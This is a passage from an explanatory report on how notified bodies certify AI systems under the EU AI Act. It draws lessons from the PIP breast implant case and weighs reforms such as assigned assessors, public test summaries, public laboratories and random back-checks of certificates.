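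Liability also depends on whether victims can prove what happened to them. According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the judges rejected another 6,205 claims, almost a third of the total, because the documents did not establish that the women had the implant model that TÜV Rheinland had certified. Proof would often be harder for people harmed by AI. A rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved, and the employer may lawfully have deleted the log that records which version produced the score. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state assumes liability, but insurance doesn't help people who don't know they have a claim or can't prove it.

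Critics also doubt that there are enough people who understand machine learning, statistics and the product's own field. Established notified bodies point to their knowledge of the sector, which is useful. Someone who has assessed X-ray equipment for 20 years will probably notice that a test set contains no blurred images. Accreditation gives some assurance of competence, but Jacobs and colleagues point out that the requirements an assessor must meet depend partly on the assessment procedure assigned to the product. A body accredited to audit management systems, for example, has not necessarily shown that it can run an accuracy test.

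But lack of expertise doesn't explain the PIP case. The old Directive required the audit team to include someone with experience of the technology, and an auditor can compare a year's gel purchases with a year's production without understanding silicone. Several of the most useful checks for AI also require persistence more than technical knowledge, such as asking a hospital how many images it supplied.

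Critics also complain about secrecy. The AI Act binds notified bodies to confidentiality, and much of what they learn about a product never reaches its buyers. After the 2023 rulings, the French medical journal Prescrire wrote that patients, victims and court experts were hoping for judgments in favour of disclosing the clinical data that manufacturers and notified bodies hold. There is a good argument for some secrecy, because a provider that fears leaks will hand over less, and patients' medical images are private. But a notified body could publish test results, such as the number of melanomas in a test and the number the system found, without revealing any photographs.

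### Assessors that use AI themselves

Notified bodies have begun to use AI in their own work, which might ease the staff shortage. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* covers a panel on the use of AI by notified bodies and manufacturers, held at a conference in Barcelona in November 2026. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that speakers at the same conference asked for a simpler European framework for AI in healthcare products, urged regulatory staff to learn more about AI, and warned against relying on it too much.

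Technical documentation can be very long, and a language model could quickly search it for mismatches like those in the stadium company's file. But if the provider used a similar model to write the documentation, the text would be fluent and consistent, and the assessor's model would find nothing wrong. A reviewer who trusted that result might never trace a figure back to the records behind it.

A notified body can test such a tool the way it should expect providers to test theirs. It could plant 40 mismatches in old files and count how many the tool finds. If the tool finds 36, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 77% to 96%. The notified body should also count false alarms and repeat the test with its reviewers using the tool, since they may stop looking for problems that the tool doesn't flag.

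### Four possible reforms

The reforms under discussion address different weaknesses:

| Reform | Weakness it addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An authority assigns the assessor and pays a fixed fee | Providers can pick a lenient assessor | Too few qualified bodies for some types of system |
| Back-checks of a random sample of assessments | Nobody verifies the assessor's work | Lenient thresholds, unless somebody reviews those too |
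| Public summaries of the tests | Buyers can't see the evidence | An accurate summary of an unsuitable test |
| Public test laboratories | Providers control the test cases | Delays, and results for outdated versions |

Assigning assessors, rather than letting providers choose them, has the best experimental support, though only as part of the Gujarat package. The EU has moved in this direction for systems that are built on a company's own general-purpose model and that the AI Office is responsible for assessing. The Commission entrusts those assessments to a notified body, so the provider apparently can't choose its assessor. Extending this to all biometric systems would be difficult in 2027, because random assignment would make little difference if only one or two bodies were available. Paying assessors from a central fund would also require a source of money, probably a levy on providers.

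Public summaries would be cheaper. Medical-device law already requires one for implants and other devices in the highest risk class, and the notified body has to validate it. But most diagnostic software is in a lower class. The contents would have to be compulsory, because only 24% of the American summaries described earlier gave the device's sensitivity. It would be enough to require the version, the threshold, the numbers of positive and negative cases, the numbers of false positives and false negatives, and who ran the test.

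Public laboratories can collect test cases that no provider has seen, as the National Physical Laboratory did for the British police software. That test took about two years from commission to publication, which is too long for a product with several new versions a year. Article 84 of the AI Act provides for EU testing facilities to support market surveillance authorities. These facilities could also serve as the second laboratory for back-checks, which need to cover only a sample of products.

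Back-checks are probably the best place to start. They work even with a single notified body, they still let the provider choose its assessor, and their cost is easy to limit. If a repeat test costs as much as the original, checking one certificate in five adds 20% to the total testing cost. The authority that designates notified bodies could use the results when it decides whether to renew, restrict or withdraw a designation.
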